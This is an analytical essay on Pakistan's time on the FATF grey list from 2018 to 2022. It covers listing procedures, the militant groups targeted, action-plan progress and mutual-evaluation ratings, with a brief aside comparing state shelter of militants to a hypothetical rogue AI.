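# Pakistan on the FATF grey list, 2018–2022: financial pressure on a state that hosts militant groups

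## The FATF, its grey list and the militant groups in Pakistan

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body in Paris that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Terrorist financing means raising, moving or providing money or property for terrorists, and is a separate crime from the violence itself. From June 2018 to October 2022 the FATF kept Pakistan on its "grey list", a public list of states that have weak controls and have promised to fix them. Several armed groups operate from Pakistan, among them Lashkar-e-Taiba, which India and the United States blame for the 2008 attacks on Mumbai. To leave the list, Pakistan had to act against the finances of groups that, according to critics, its army had helped to build.

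Observers disagree about how much changed under the pressure and whether the listing caused the changes. The answer also interests people who write about the governance of artificial intelligence, because some of them want international AI rules modelled on the FATF's, and because a state might one day shelter a rogue AI (a system that acts outside the control of its developers and of any legitimate authority, against human interests), much as Pakistan is accused of sheltering armed groups.

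### How the FATF works

The G7 governments created the task force at their Paris summit in July 1989, in a short paragraph on drugs in the summit's economic declaration. It is not based on a treaty. According to the legal commentary *Financial Action Task Force Mandate 2012–2020*, its recommendations are not legally binding, and it uses mutual evaluations to check whether states follow them.

A mutual evaluation is a periodic peer review in which officials from other countries read a state's laws, visit it and grade it on technical compliance and effectiveness. A state can do well on one and badly on the other. Technical compliance is whether its laws and rules match the FATF's 40 Recommendations, which range from the definition of crimes to the checks a bank must make on a new customer. Effectiveness is whether the system produces results, judged on 11 "immediate outcomes" such as whether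 the authorities prosecute people who fund terrorism.

The FATF has about 40 members, including India and China but not Pakistan. Nine regional bodies extend the same standards to other countries, bringing the total to over 200 jurisdictions, according to Mongolia's Financial Intelligence Unit. Pakistan belongs to one of these bodies, the Asia/Pacific Group on Money Laundering (APG), which evaluates it. Pakistan therefore has a say in the APG but no vote of its own in the FATF plenary, which decides which countries go on the lists.

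The FATF's rules have no legal force, so it relies mainly on publicity to get states to follow them. ESAAMLG, the APG's counterpart in eastern and southern Africa, calls the FATF a "policy-making body" that works to generate political will for reform. The FATF's own account of the procedure, *High-risk and other monitored jurisdictions*, says that the public warnings put pressure on states that want to keep their position in the global economy. Governments then pass the warnings to their banks, which decide for themselves how wary to be. Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) reported that in October 2026 the US Treasury's financial crimes office told American financial institutions to consider the FATF's stance on each listed country when they review their own policies.

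### Getting on the list and getting off

By the FATF account, a state comes up for review in one of three ways:

- It stays out of the regional bodies, or does not allow timely publication of its evaluation.
- An FATF member or a regional body nominates it, on the ground of a specific risk of money laundering, terrorist financing or the financing of weapons proliferation.
- It does badly in its mutual evaluation. Twenty or more failing technical grades ("non-compliant" or "partially compliant") are enough. So are three or more among six core Recommendations, which deal with the money-laundering offence, the terrorist-financing offence, asset freezes, customer checks, record-keeping and reports of suspicious transactions. On effectiveness, the trigger is a "low" grade on six of the 11 outcomes, or "low" or "moderate" on nine with at least two of them "low".

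A single delegation can nominate a state that has not received poor ratings, which matters for a state with a hostile neighbour in the FATF. The plenary decides by consensus, though, so a nomination alone does not put a state on the list.

A state that comes under review because of poor evaluation results gets a year of observation to fix its worst faults. The FATF has given priority to countries with larger financial sectors, using USD 5 billion in assets as an example of a threshold. For the next round of evaluations, the FATF (2024) raised that figure to USD 10 billion, added its own members and high-income countries to the priority group regardless of size, and largely exempted the least developed countries. It expected these changes could halve the number of low-capacity countries it lists.

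If the state makes too little progress during the year, a regional panel of reviewers called a Joint Group drafts an action plan, a list of items that the state undertakes to complete by set dates. The state is consulted on the draft, according to the Financial Intelligence Authority (2025) of Uganda, a country that has been through the process. The government must then commit to the plan at a high political level. Pakistan sent its letter of commitment on 22 June 2018, a week before its listing, according to its Press Information Department (2018). The state then goes on the list of "jurisdictions under increased monitoring", commonly called the grey list, and reports regularly to the Joint Group. The FATF publishes its decisions every February, June and October.

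A country on the grey list risks being moved to the black list, officially "jurisdictions subject to a call for action". The FATF asks all countries to apply extra checks to business with blacklisted countries and, in the worst cases, to impose counter-measures. In October 2026 the black list had three countries. Iran and North Korea faced counter-measures, and Myanmar faced only the extra checks.

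To leave the grey list, a state must complete all or nearly all of its action plan. The FATF then sends a team to confirm that reforms are under way and that the government has the commitment and capacity to sustain them. The team examines the state's laws, agencies, prosecutions and political backing. If the visit goes well, the next plenary can remove the state from the list. Nobody has to show that a particular armed group has become poorer or weaker, so a government could in principle pass in good faith while the group remained active.

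*"Black and grey" lists*, a page by Madagascar's financial intelligence unit, SAMIFIN, calls the FATF's listing procedure effective. It reports that by October 2024, 85 of the 112 jurisdictions that the FATF had publicly identified had made the necessary reforms and left the lists. But the FATF itself decides what counts as reform, so the figure measures how many states met the FATF's own requirements.

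### The groups and the state

Lashkar-e-Taiba (LeT) grew out of a religious movement that Hafiz Saeed and others founded in Pakistan in the 1980s. The group's main aim is to end Indian rule in Kashmir, which India and Pakistan both claim. It is best known for the November 2008 attack in Mumbai, in which ten gunmen killed 166 people over three days.

Pakistan had banned LeT in January 2002. Saeed carried on at the head of Jamaat-ud-Dawa (JuD), a preaching organisation with schools and clinics, and a charity called the Falah-e-Insaniat Foundation (FIF) later ran ambulances and disaster relief. The UN Security Council treats both as LeT under other names, though JuD has denied the connection. These name changes are a large part of why the money is hard to stop. A donation to an ambulance service looks like charity, and often is. If the state bans one foundation, the same people can open another.

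The second relevant group is Jaish-e-Mohammed (JeM). Its leader, Masood Azhar, founded it in 2000, after India freed him from prison at the end of 1999 to meet a demand by hijackers of an Indian airliner. *Pakistan raises bounty on Masood Azhar ahead of crucial FATF meet* (Singh, 2026) links JeM to the 2001 attack on India's parliament, the 2016 attack at Pathankot and the February 2019 Pulwama bombing, which killed 40 Indian security personnel.

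These names matter to the FATF because they are on a UN sanctions list. The list grew out of Security Council Resolution 1267 of 1999, which was aimed at the Taliban, and now covers people and groups linked to al-Qaida and ISIL, the Islamic State group. JeM has been on it since 2001, LeT since 2005 and Saeed since December 2008. Azhar was added only in May 2019, after China dropped its objection. Every UN member must freeze the assets of those on the list and stop anyone on its territory from funding them. One of the FATF's core Recommendations requires these measures, which it calls targeted financial sanctions, and the FATF assesses how well each state carries them out.

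India, the United States and many scholars of the region say that Pakistan's army, through its Inter-Services Intelligence directorate (ISI), armed and protected such groups from about 1990 as a cheap way to tie down a much larger Indian army in Kashmir. Singh, who writes for the Indian newspaper *The Pioneer*, states as fact that the ISI helped found JeM but offers no evidence. Pakistan's governments deny sponsoring the groups. They have long said that they give Kashmiris moral, political and diplomatic support, and they point to the bans and to the many thousands of Pakistanis whom other militants have killed. Critics answer that Saeed lived openly in Lahore and addressed rallies for years after the United States offered up to $10 million in 2012 for information that would help convict him.

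A third reading, between these two, is that a government might leave LeT alone because it fears the fight. LeT has mostly refrained from attacking the Pakistani state and has a following in Punjab, the country's most populous province. Whether a state hosts a dangerous group by choice, by tolerance or out of weakness matters a good deal for a financial penalty, because a penalty can change what a government wants but does much less when the government already wants to act and cannot.

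### The first round, 2008–2015

The FATF had tried to put pressure on Pakistan before the 2018 listing. In February 2008 it warned that faults in Pakistan's controls made the international financial system vulnerable (FATF 2008). The wording was mild, and the FATF did not call on banks to make extra checks for Pakistan, as it did for Iran and Uzbekistan in the same statement. It repeated the warning in October 2008 and February 2009.

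In June 2010 Pakistan made its first high-level commitment and received an action plan, which the FATF's *Improving Global AML/CFT Compliance* (2010) summarised in five items. Pakistan had to show that it had adequately criminalised money laundering and terrorist financing and could find, freeze and confiscate terrorist assets. It also had to run a working financial intelligence unit (the office that receives banks' reports of suspicious transactions), regulate money-transfer businesses and control cash at the border.

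Pakistan's progress was slow. In February 2012 the FATF (2012) put it in its Public Statement, the forerunner of today's black list, with 14 other states that had made too little progress or had no plan. Pakistan was in the lower tier, for which the FATF asked its members to "consider the risks" but did not call for counter-measures. Pakistan had improved its training and its financial intelligence unit, but it still lacked legislation on the terrorist-financing offence and the power to freeze assets, the two items that bore most directly on armed groups.

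By June 2014 Pakistan was back on the milder list, and the FATF's *Améliorer la conformité aux normes de LBC/FT dans le monde* (2014) recorded all five items as substantially addressed. An on-site visit followed. A Pakistani minister later told the Karachi newspaper Dawn that he had also written to the FATF's president about further steps, such as including financial controls in the country's new National Action Plan against terrorism. In February 2015 the plenary removed Pakistan from the list.

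Seven states, including Pakistan, left the list on the same day, and the FATF's *Improving Global AML/CFT Compliance* (2015) stated in nearly identical language that each had "established the legal and regulatory framework" that its plan required. It named specific unfinished work for only two of them. Kuwait's concerned a different UN resolution on terrorism, while Pakistan's was to implement fully Resolution 1267, which covered LeT and JeM. Pakistan had procedures for freezing terrorist assets but had yet to apply them fully to the groups on its own soil. It was put back on the list a little over three years later.

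Two facts weaken the case that the first round changed things only on paper. First, the examination became harder between the rounds. The FATF revised its process in 2015 to consider whether measures work in practice, so a state that had passed before could fail in 2018 without getting worse. Second, relapse was common. The FATF's *On going process 29.06.2018* (2018) listed eight states with deficiencies, and four of them (Ethiopia, Pakistan, Sri Lanka, and Trinidad and Tobago) had received action plans by 2010, left the list and come back. Trinidad and Tobago relapsed even though it has no equivalent of Pakistan's Inter-Services Intelligence (ISI). Pakistan's relapse is probably due partly to early action plans that rewarded legislation. The unfinished work on Resolution 1267 is peculiar to Pakistan and makes the second round a real test.

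### Substantive and cosmetic change

A change is substantive if it reduces a group's ability to raise money, recruit or attack, and if it outlasts the pressure that produced it. Cosmetic changes satisfy the assessor but leave the group's abilities largely as they were. Because both definitions depend on how the group is affected, a new law is neither until somebody uses it. Many cases fall in between. For example, a government might jail a leader whose deputies keep the organisation running, or shut down fund-raising for four years and then let it resume.

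Several kinds of evidence help to show how deep Pakistan's reforms went, and they support different conclusions. Official scores from the APG and the FATF are the most systematic, but the reviewers depend heavily on what the state shows them. Court records are harder to stage because a conviction has a date, a charge and a sentence, although an appeal can overturn it and a prisoner may still give orders. The government under review supplies the counts of frozen accounts and seized schools. Economic estimates of what the listing cost Pakistan are more useful for explaining why the reforms happened than how deep they went. If the listing cost little, something else probably drove the reforms.

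Singh reports that in September 2026, a few weeks before an FATF plenary, Pakistan's Federal Investigation Agency raised its reward for information leading to Azhar's arrest from 5 million to 7 million rupees. If the increase was a response to the meeting, the FATF still has influence over Pakistan four years after the delisting, but the increase may also have been only for show.

The groups' attacks, recruitment and collections come closest to what the definitions require, but they are the hardest for outsiders to observe. Even the whereabouts of JeM's leader, Masood Azhar, are in doubt. Pakistan has maintained since 2021 that he is in Afghanistan, which the Taliban government there denies. The Hindustan Times' *India set to corner Pakistan on Masood Azhar issue at FATF meet* (2026) reports that India built its case for the October 2026 plenary on that denial, but it also cites people familiar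 with the matter who believe that he was recently in Kabul and travelled to two provinces on the Pakistani border. Singh's sources in Indian intelligence place him in Nawabshah, in southern Pakistan. Both accounts could be true if he moves around. India still raised his case at the plenary. The Hindustan Times' *FATF chief* (2026) reported that the FATF's chief said Pakistan was taking measures against terrorist financing.

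## How Pakistan was listed and what the action plan demanded

### The nomination of February 2018

Pakistan came under review because other countries nominated it. The APG finished evaluating the country only in 2019, so poor grades played no part in the first decision. At the Paris plenary of February 2018, the United States proposed putting Pakistan on the grey list, and Britain, France and Germany co-sponsored the proposal, according to Dawn's *Action plan negotiated with FATF to be implemented* (2018). Dawn linked the move to worsening US-Pakistan relations since August 2017, when President Trump announced a new South Asia policy and accused Pakistan of housing the militants whom American troops were fighting in Afghanistan.

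Pakistan tried to stop the motion. Shortly before the plenary, the government issued an ordinance that made every UN-listed group a terrorist group under Pakistani law. The Friday Times (2018), a Lahore weekly, reported that the authorities followed up by closing JuD's offices, transferring FIF's ambulances, and handing JuD's religious schooling to the provincial governments.

For a day or two this seemed to have worked. Press accounts at the time said that China, Turkey and the Gulf Cooperation Council (itself an FATF member) opposed the American motion, and Pakistan's foreign minister announced that there was no consensus and that the country had won a three-month pause. The United States then sought what The Friday Times called an "unprecedented second vote", though the FATF decides by consensus. According to the same press accounts, China and the Gulf states dropped their objections between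 the two discussions, and Turkey could not hold out alone.

A spokesman for Pakistan's Foreign Office told reporters in June that the plenary had agreed in February to list the country and to use the time in between to negotiate an action plan, Dawn reported. Pakistan could therefore negotiate the terms of the plan but not the listing, and failure to agree on a plan would have put it on the black list.

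Miftah Ismail, the finance minister who led the Pakistani delegation in February, described the negotiation to The Friday Times. In April the reviewers sent Pakistan a questionnaire that focused on the organisations linked to Hafiz Saeed. Pakistan's answers were discussed at a meeting in Bangkok, where the FATF side proposed a plan. The caretaker government in office for the July 2018 election settled the final version. Ismail rejected a theory that the listing had grown out of the case of Habib Bank, a large Pakistani bank that paid a New York state regulator $225 million in 2017 over weak controls. But Salman Shah, a former caretaker finance minister, thought weak controls in the banks were one reason for the listing.

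### What the plan asked for

The FATF published only a ten-point summary of the plan, on 29 June 2018. Two days earlier, Rana (2018) had published a fuller account from finance ministry sources in *Pakistan enacts ambitious reforms to comply with FATF*. It described 26 actions over 15 months, with a first batch due in January 2019, a second in May and the rest in September. The FATF later counted 27 items and put the last deadline in October, so the leaked version was probably not quite final.

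The ten points fall into four groups. On supervision, FATF asked Pakistan to show that it understood its terrorist financing risks and that its regulators checked the riskiest institutions hardest. It also wanted proof that penalties made banks behave better. According to Rana, Pakistan had told the reviewers that it had fined 31 banks about 1.7 billion rupees since 2015. The total fined does not show whether a bank has stopped taking a banned group's money.

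The second group concerned cash and informal transfers. Many Pakistanis send money through hawala or hundi brokers. A customer hands over cash in one city, the broker's partner pays out the same sum in another, and the two brokers settle up later without a bank record. The plan required the authorities to find and punish unlicensed brokers, identify cash couriers and understand how armed groups might use them, and enforce currency declarations at every port of entry. The reviewers saw a serious risk that people were smuggling bulk cash across the border for UN-listed groups.

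The plan next covered investigation and prosecution, where the reviewers had found little to credit. Pakistan's police forces are mostly provincial while much of the financial intelligence is federal, so the plan asked for better coordination between them. Investigators had to examine how money was collected, moved and spent. Their cases had to reach listed persons and anyone who acted for them, and the courts had to impose sentences heavy enough to deter. According to Rana, the reviewers complained that Pakistan had not explained whether the recent fall in terrorist attacks meant that less money was reaching terrorists. A group that had stopped bombing Pakistani cities could still be raising money for operations elsewhere, and the attack figures would hardly reflect LeT, which rarely attacked inside Pakistan.

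The last group was the largest, with nine of the 26 leaked actions. It dealt with targeted financial sanctions under Security Council Resolution 1267 and under Resolution 1373 of 2001, which obliges each state to freeze the assets of terrorists that it or its partners identify. Pakistan had to freeze land and buildings as well as bank accounts, stop listed groups from raising money, cut them off from financial services, and punish people who broke these rules. It also had to ensure that facilities controlled by listed persons were, in the FATF's words, "deprived of their resources". That clause covered the clinics, schools and ambulances through which JuD and FIF reached the public, and it was the hardest to satisfy just by renaming a facility.

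The public summary named no armed groups, but the leaked plan listed ISIS, al-Qaida, LeT, JuD, FIF, JeM, the Haqqani network (an Afghan insurgent group allied with the Taliban) and persons affiliated with the Taliban. It did not list the Pakistani Taliban, which Pakistan's army was already fighting. This omission suggests that the reviewers wanted to test Pakistan on groups it might be unwilling to act against. FATF made the names official in February 2019, eight days after the Pulwama bombing, when it stated that Pakistan did not properly understand the financing risks these groups posed. By June 2019 the published statement again referred only to "the terrorist groups".

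Nine of the plan's ten points begin with the word "demonstrating", whereas the 2010 plan had largely asked for laws and procedures. To complete the new plan, Pakistan had to produce cases, penalties, seizures and convictions, not just pass laws. The FATF described Pakistan's deficiencies as specifically about terrorist financing. Its summaries for Serbia, Sri Lanka and Tunisia at the time were shorter, at five to seven points each, and ranged over company ownership registers, lawyers and accountants, and weapons proliferation.

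In the summer of 2018, there was little sign that the government could meet the plan's demands. JuD-affiliated candidates ran in the July election, weeks after the listing, and the director of the Pak Institute for Peace Studies, an Islamabad research group, told The Friday Times that people tied to such groups were openly holding rallies. He added that the civilian government had never controlled many of the relevant decisions.

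### The scores, meeting by meeting

The table sets out the plenary's verdict at each review.

| Plenary | 2018 plan (27 items) | 2021 plan (7 items) | What the FATF said |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | Agreed | – | Pakistan joins the grey list |
| February 2019 | No count published | – | Limited progress on the January items |
| June 2019 | No count published | – | January and May deadlines missed; finish by October |
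| October 2019 | 5 | – | All deadlines expired; action to follow without significant progress by February |
| February 2020 | 14 | – | The same warning, now for June 2020 |
| June 2020 | No review | – | Pandemic pause |
| October 2020 | 21 | – | Four areas left, all on terrorist-financing cases and sanctions |
| February 2021 | 24 | – | Three items left |
| June 2021 | 26 | Agreed | One item left: cases against senior leaders |
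| October 2021 | 26 | 4 | Same item still open |
| March 2022 | 26 | 6 | One item left on each plan |
| June 2022 | Substantially complete | Substantially complete | On-site visit to follow |
| October 2022 | Complete | Complete | Pakistan leaves the list |

Pakistan made little progress in the first year. In February 2019 FATF credited it with little more than a database of currency declarations and a revised risk assessment that FATF found inadequate. In June FATF recorded that Pakistan had missed both the January and May deadlines.

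Pakistan's standing with FATF was at its lowest in October 2019, when every deadline had passed and FATF counted only five of 27 items as "largely addressed". FATF expressed "serious concerns" and warned that it would act without significant progress by February 2020. That action could include asking all countries to have their banks give special attention to business with Pakistan, which is roughly how countries in the lower tier of the black list are treated.

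By then the count had jumped to 14. The FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2020) dropped two of the ten areas, understanding of risk and coordination between agencies, and repeated the threat with a June deadline and a new emphasis on "prosecuting and penalising" terrorist financing. The FATF then paused its reviews because of the pandemic, which gave Pakistan four more months, and parliament used the summer to amend about 15 laws, as Dawn's *FATF urges Pakistan to complete action plan by Feb 2021* (2020) reported.

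By October 2020 the FATF had accepted Pakistan's work on 21 of the 27 items. FATF (2020) newly accepted the work on illegal money-transfer businesses, currency controls, penalties for banks, and the facilities that listed groups ran, and it no longer threatened further action. The remaining items covered investigation, sentencing, freezing listed persons' assets, and punishing those who helped them evade a freeze. Four months later the FATF had accepted 24 items, and its *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2021) listed the remaining three: cases against people who acted for listed groups, sanctions against them, and sentences.

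Pakistan had completed two of the three remaining items by June 2021. FATF then described the last one as showing that investigations and prosecutions "target senior leaders and commanders" of UN-listed groups. In February, it had described the item as covering people acting on the groups' behalf or at their direction. The 2018 summary had already required cases against the listed persons themselves as well as their agents, so the June wording was probably not a new demand, although a critic could call it one. More likely, the reviewers had accepted the cases against followers by June and were spelling out what was still missing.

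The same meeting added a second plan based on the APG's evaluation, which had started the usual twelve months of observation in October 2019 (Press Information Department, *Pakistan Reaffirms Commitment to Implement FATF Action Plan*, 2019). The new plan dealt mainly with money laundering and required more investigations and confiscations, better cooperation with foreign courts, checks on professions such as lawyers and estate agents, and penalties for companies that hide their real owners. Hammad Azhar, the minister who ran Pakistan's FATF effort, promised to finish it within 12 months and expected it to be easier because Pakistan faced less risk from money laundering than from terrorism (Newsweek Pakistan, *Energy Minister Hammad Azhar claims government will complete APG action plan*).

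He was about right. By October 2021 Pakistan had dealt with four of the seven new items, for a total of 30 out of 34, according to Dawn's *Pakistan likely to remain on FATF grey list until June*. By March 2022 it had dealt with six, according to the FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2022), leaving only the need for a sustained record of complex money-laundering cases. The old terrorist-financing item stayed open throughout that year.

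In June 2022 FATF accepted that Pakistan had shown it was pursuing senior leaders and found the two plans "substantially completed". Inspectors visited around the start of September, and on 21 October the plenary removed Pakistan from the list. The process had taken 52 months instead of the planned 15. Five of the other seven states on the June 2018 list had left by February 2020. The remaining two, Syria and Yemen, had completed their plans years earlier, but war had kept inspectors out.

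### Reading the scores

Pakistan first completed the items on bank supervision, hawala and currency controls, along with the takeover of the groups' facilities. The last items to close required courts to convict and punish people in the armed groups, and cases against leaders came at the very end. If Pakistan had simply lacked skilled regulators and investigators, the money-laundering cases would probably have been just as slow, since they are technically harder, but they were much quicker. This suggests that reluctance was the main cause of the delay, though a government afraid of violent retaliation would produce the same pattern.

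The totals are a less reliable measure of progress. The *Press Release on FATF Plenary* (2020) from Pakistan's Press Information Department shows that items were graded "incomplete", "partially addressed" or "largely addressed", and only the last grade counted towards the total. In October 2020 the FATF upgraded nine items. Seven of them account for the rise from 14 to 21, so the other two presumably went from "incomplete" to "partially addressed" without changing the total. A sudden rise in the total can therefore reflect small final improvements on items that had been progressing slowly.

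Calling an item "largely addressed" also involves a judgement about how much is enough, and the FATF's wording changed over time. Until February 2021 it reported items as "largely addressed". From June 2021 it reported 26 as "completed", yet in October of that year its president, Marcus Pleyer, still described the combined total as items "addressed or largely addressed". Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs went further in *Pakistan Exits FATF Grey List* (2022), announcing that the country had completed "all substantial, technical and procedural requirements" of both plans.

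The detailed reports in which the Joint Group weighed the evidence are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell which cases persuaded it, how many convictions were enough, or whether any delegation argued for a lower grade. This matters most for the rise from five items to 14 between October 2019 and February 2020, because the published statements fit any of three explanations. Pakistan may have done a lot of real work in the four months after receiving an ultimatum, the reviewers may have credited steps that were too recent to count in October, or members who did not want a blacklisting may have read the evidence leniently.

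Completing an action plan also does not mean that the FATF approves of a country's conduct overall. The plenary that removed Pakistan from the grey list also removed Nicaragua, which had met the commitments in its plan. The FATF did so while stating that it was "strongly concerned" that Nicaragua's government was misusing FATF standards to suppress charities (FATF, 2022).

### Why Pakistan never reached the black list

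The usual explanation for why Pakistan was not blacklisted is its friends in the plenary. The FATF works by consensus, so a few determined members can stop a blacklisting, and newspapers in the region commonly put the necessary number at three. In June 2019, Global Village Space's *FATF encourages Pakistan to implement action plan by October, 2019* (2019) reported that Turkey, China and Malaysia had assured Pakistan of their support despite Indian efforts. The same three backed Pakistan in February 2020, when the FATF's review group recommended keeping it on the grey list, according to the South Asia Terrorism Portal (2020), an Indian database of news on armed conflict. A week before that plenary, Turkey's president had promised Pakistan's parliament his country's help at the FATF. The FATF's president that year was also Chinese, but the president chairs the meeting and cannot decide its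 outcome.

The positions of the other members are less clear. Rana (2020), in *FATF 'recognises Pakistan's efforts' to fulfil action plan*, reported that the "vast majority" of members recognised Pakistan's efforts. The Times of India, relayed by the South Asia Terrorism Portal, reported that almost all of them except Turkey and Malaysia delivered a stern message. Both reports could be accurate, since a delegation can praise progress and demand more in the same speech, and China could have joined in the stern message and still opposed a blacklisting. But because the meetings are closed, rumours also circulate. Dawn noted that in October 2020 Pakistani officials had to deny reports that Saudi Arabia had voted against them.

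FATF president Marcus Pleyer explained in October 2020 that the organisation gives countries that keep completing action plan items "a chance to repair the outstanding issues", BNN Bloomberg (2020) reported. Asked about Pakistan that month, he said it was "safer" from the black list but called the six open items "very serious", according to Dawn's *FATF says good, but not good enough*.

The FATF's treatment of other states gives some support to this account. Panama's deadlines ran out in January 2021, and the FATF threatened it in October 2021, March 2022 and June 2022 but had not blacklisted it by the time Pakistan left the grey list. Cambodia's deadlines had also expired by June 2021, and it too stayed on the grey list. Myanmar, which the FATF criticised for making almost no progress, was blacklisted in October 2022, on the day Pakistan came off the grey list. In February 2020, at the meeting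 that gave Pakistan four more months, FATF (2020) called for full counter-measures against Iran because, two years after its plan expired, it had still not enacted two international conventions in line with FATF standards. Iran was already on the black list, so the two decisions are not strictly comparable, but the FATF gave more time to the state that kept making progress and not to the one that had stalled.

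This makes the FATF's patience with Pakistan look fairly ordinary from February 2020 on. In October 2019, however, Pakistan had a weak claim to more time, because it had addressed only five of the 27 items, missed its deadlines and relapsed before. Its allies probably mattered most then, though the FATF still gave it only four months. The FATF also had a practical reason for caution. BNN Bloomberg reported that the International Monetary Fund had warned that a downgrade could endanger its $6 billion programme for Pakistan, and many governments in the FATF plenary have a stake in IMF lending.

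### Was the process political?

Pakistani officials called the plan politically motivated even as they accepted it, according to Rana. Amjad Shoaib, a retired military official, told Shams (2019) of the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle that the FATF was "an instrument in the hands of big powers" and that India and the United States had ganged up on Pakistan. He believed that Washington was using the threat of the black list to make Pakistan deliver the Afghan Taliban to peace talks. Usman Kakar, a Pakistani senator, instead told Shams that the FATF would give Pakistan more time because Washington needed Islamabad. The FATF did give more time, in October 2019 and again in February 2020, and the United States signed its agreement with the Taliban eight days after the second extension. Kakar's prediction was correct, but the FATF's usual practice alone would have supported the same prediction.

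India's role is better documented because Indian officials did not hide it. India dismissed the 2019 arrests of Saeed and other LeT figures as an eyewash and demanded a blacklisting, Shams reported. An Indian official co-chaired the Joint Group that graded Pakistan's reports, and in March 2019 Pakistan's finance minister asked the FATF to replace him with someone from another country. In July 2021 Indian newspapers quoted the foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, telling members of his party that India's efforts had kept Pakistan on the grey list, and Pakistan's government took his remark as a confession.

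The South Asia Terrorism Portal relayed Indian diplomats' reply that the process was technical and that Pakistan was politicising it, with the public help of Turkish and Malaysian leaders. The FATF also described its decisions as procedural. When an India Today journalist asked about Pakistan in October 2020, Pleyer replied that members had decided "by consensus" what was outstanding and that an inspection would follow once Pakistan had finished, Dawn reported. The consensus rule limits what a single hostile member can do, so India could not get Pakistan blacklisted in four years of trying. But politics still matters, because a small group of friendly members can block a decision. In February 2018, the listing depended on whether two of the objectors would maintain their objections.

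Politics seems to explain when the FATF looked at Pakistan and how hard some members pushed, but it explains much less of what the FATF found. The central demand, effective sanctions on UN-listed groups, was the one issue the FATF had left open when it released Pakistan in 2015, more than two years before relations with Washington soured. A separate evaluation by the APG, of which Pakistan is a member, then found enough further weaknesses to require the second plan. Khalid Hameed Farooqi, a Pakistani journalist in Brussels, told Shams that when Islamabad sent diplomats to Washington, Paris and Brussels in 2017 to talk about Indian abuses in Kashmir, officials there told them to act against Hafiz Saeed first. That was several months before anyone nominated Pakistan.

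## Compliance ratings, effectiveness ratings and the charge of cosmetic reform

The FATF counted completed items in Pakistan's action plan, while the APG graded the country's whole system against money laundering and terrorist financing. Two figures from the APG's assessment dominate the argument over whether the reforms were cosmetic: by September 2022 Pakistan satisfied 38 of the FATF's 40 Recommendations, and its official effectiveness grade was "low" on 10 of the 11 outcomes. The evidence behind the effectiveness grades is more than three years older than the evidence behind the compliance figure, which weakens the impression that Pakistan passed the laws and enforced almost none of them.

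### What a mutual evaluation grades

The Joint Group confidentially assessed Pakistan against a list of items specific to that country. In a mutual evaluation, assessors examine every country on the same questions, from how notaries check their clients to whether the state blocks money for weapons of mass destruction. They give reasons for each grade, and the APG publishes the whole report.

Each Recommendation gets one of four grades: "compliant" (no shortcomings), "largely compliant" (minor shortcomings), "partially compliant" (moderate shortcomings) or "non-compliant" (major shortcomings). The top two count as passes. Effectiveness is rated "high", "substantial", "moderate" or "low", and "low" means that the state achieves the outcome barely or not at all.

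Two of the 11 outcomes concern armed groups most directly. Under outcome 9, the state must investigate and prosecute people who finance terrorism and punish them heavily enough to deter others. Under outcome 10, it must stop terrorists from raising, moving and using money and from abusing charities. As with the action plan, assessors need not estimate how much money a group has left, although public fundraising by a banned group would lower the grade.

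The evaluation and the action plan were formally separate, but their schedules were close together. Dawn's *Three reviews to determine Pakistan’s place on FATF list* cites an official who said that the APG would finish its review on 23 August 2019 and that a further round of talks would open in Bangkok on 5 September, ahead of the FATF's October plenary.

### The evaluation of October 2018

The assessors visited Pakistan in October 2018, four months after the listing, so their findings describe the country before the action plan had much effect. APG members discussed the report at their annual meeting in Canberra in August 2019, and the APG published it that October.

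FATF's *Pakistan's measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing* (2019) rates Pakistan compliant with one Recommendation, largely compliant with nine, partially compliant with 26 and non-compliant with four. It rates effectiveness "low" on ten outcomes and "moderate" only on international cooperation. Pakistan met all three thresholds for FATF review, any one of which is enough. It had 30 failing technical grades, against a threshold of 20, and ten "low" outcomes, against a threshold of six. It also failed three of the six core Recommendations (on asset freezes, customer checks and reports of suspicious transactions), exactly the number required. So Pakistan would have come under review in 2019 even if the United States had never nominated it, although it would then have had a year of observation in which to avoid the list.

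The assessors concluded that Pakistan had not done enough to carry out Resolution 1267 against everyone on the UN list, particularly people linked to LeT, JuD and FIF, including Hafiz Saeed. Pakistan's rules were partly at fault. The APG's *2nd Follow-Up Report Mutual Evaluation of Pakistan* (2021) recalls that Pakistan was slow to give effect to UN listings in 2018 and did not oblige every person and company to freeze a listed group's assets without delay. It also had no enforceable rules to keep the post office, the state savings scheme or estate agents from serving such groups.

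Another fault was poor information sharing between agencies. Provincial counter-terrorism police investigate terrorist financing in Pakistan, but the Financial Monitoring Unit, which receives banks' reports of suspicious transactions, could not pass its analysis to them. The police could obtain the information only during an investigation and with a court's permission. The police who should have opened a case might therefore never learn that a bank had reported a suspicious donation.

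The government had also underestimated the risk. Its 2017 analysis of terrorist financing, which the assessors called "perfunctory", rated the threat as medium. According to the APG's *1st Follow-Up Report Mutual Evaluation of Pakistan* (2020), Pakistan raised the rating to medium-high and then, in a new national assessment of September 2019, to high. The new assessment confirmed that charities and fund-raising supplied money to almost all of the eight groups of concern in the FATF's nomination paper, and that terrorist organisations used registered charities as fronts. The APG gave FIF as an example. The government had long treated such bodies as charities, and it wrote the new assessment under FATF pressure.

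In the 2018 grades, Pakistan's terrorist-financing offence, money-laundering offence and powers of confiscation were all largely compliant. These were among the laws that the FATF had asked for in the first round, between 2010 and 2015. Yet the outcomes that depend on them, covering investigation, prosecution and confiscation, were all rated "low". Because these grades come from the same visit, they show that Pakistan could have adequate laws on terrorist financing for years and hardly use them.

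On the day the evaluation became public, Pakistan's Press Information Department (2019) stressed that the grades described the country only up to October 2018 and claimed "considerable progress" since then, including on UN sanctions. It was right about the cutoff date, which still matters when people quote the ten "low" grades today.

### From 10 passes to 38

After the evaluation, the APG placed Pakistan in the strictest of its three categories of follow-up. A country in follow-up reports back periodically and can ask for new ratings on Recommendations where it thinks it has fixed its shortcomings. Pakistan went through four rounds of follow-up.

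| Evidence up to | Compliant | Largely compliant | Partially compliant | Non-compliant | Passes out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2018 (evaluation) | 1 | 9 | 26 | 4 | 10 |
| February 2020 | 2 | 9 | 25 | 4 | 11 |
| October 2020 | 7 | 24 | 7 | 2 | 31 |
| February 2021 | 8 | 27 | 3 | 2 | 35 |
| February 2022 | 9 | 29 | 2 | 0 | 38 |

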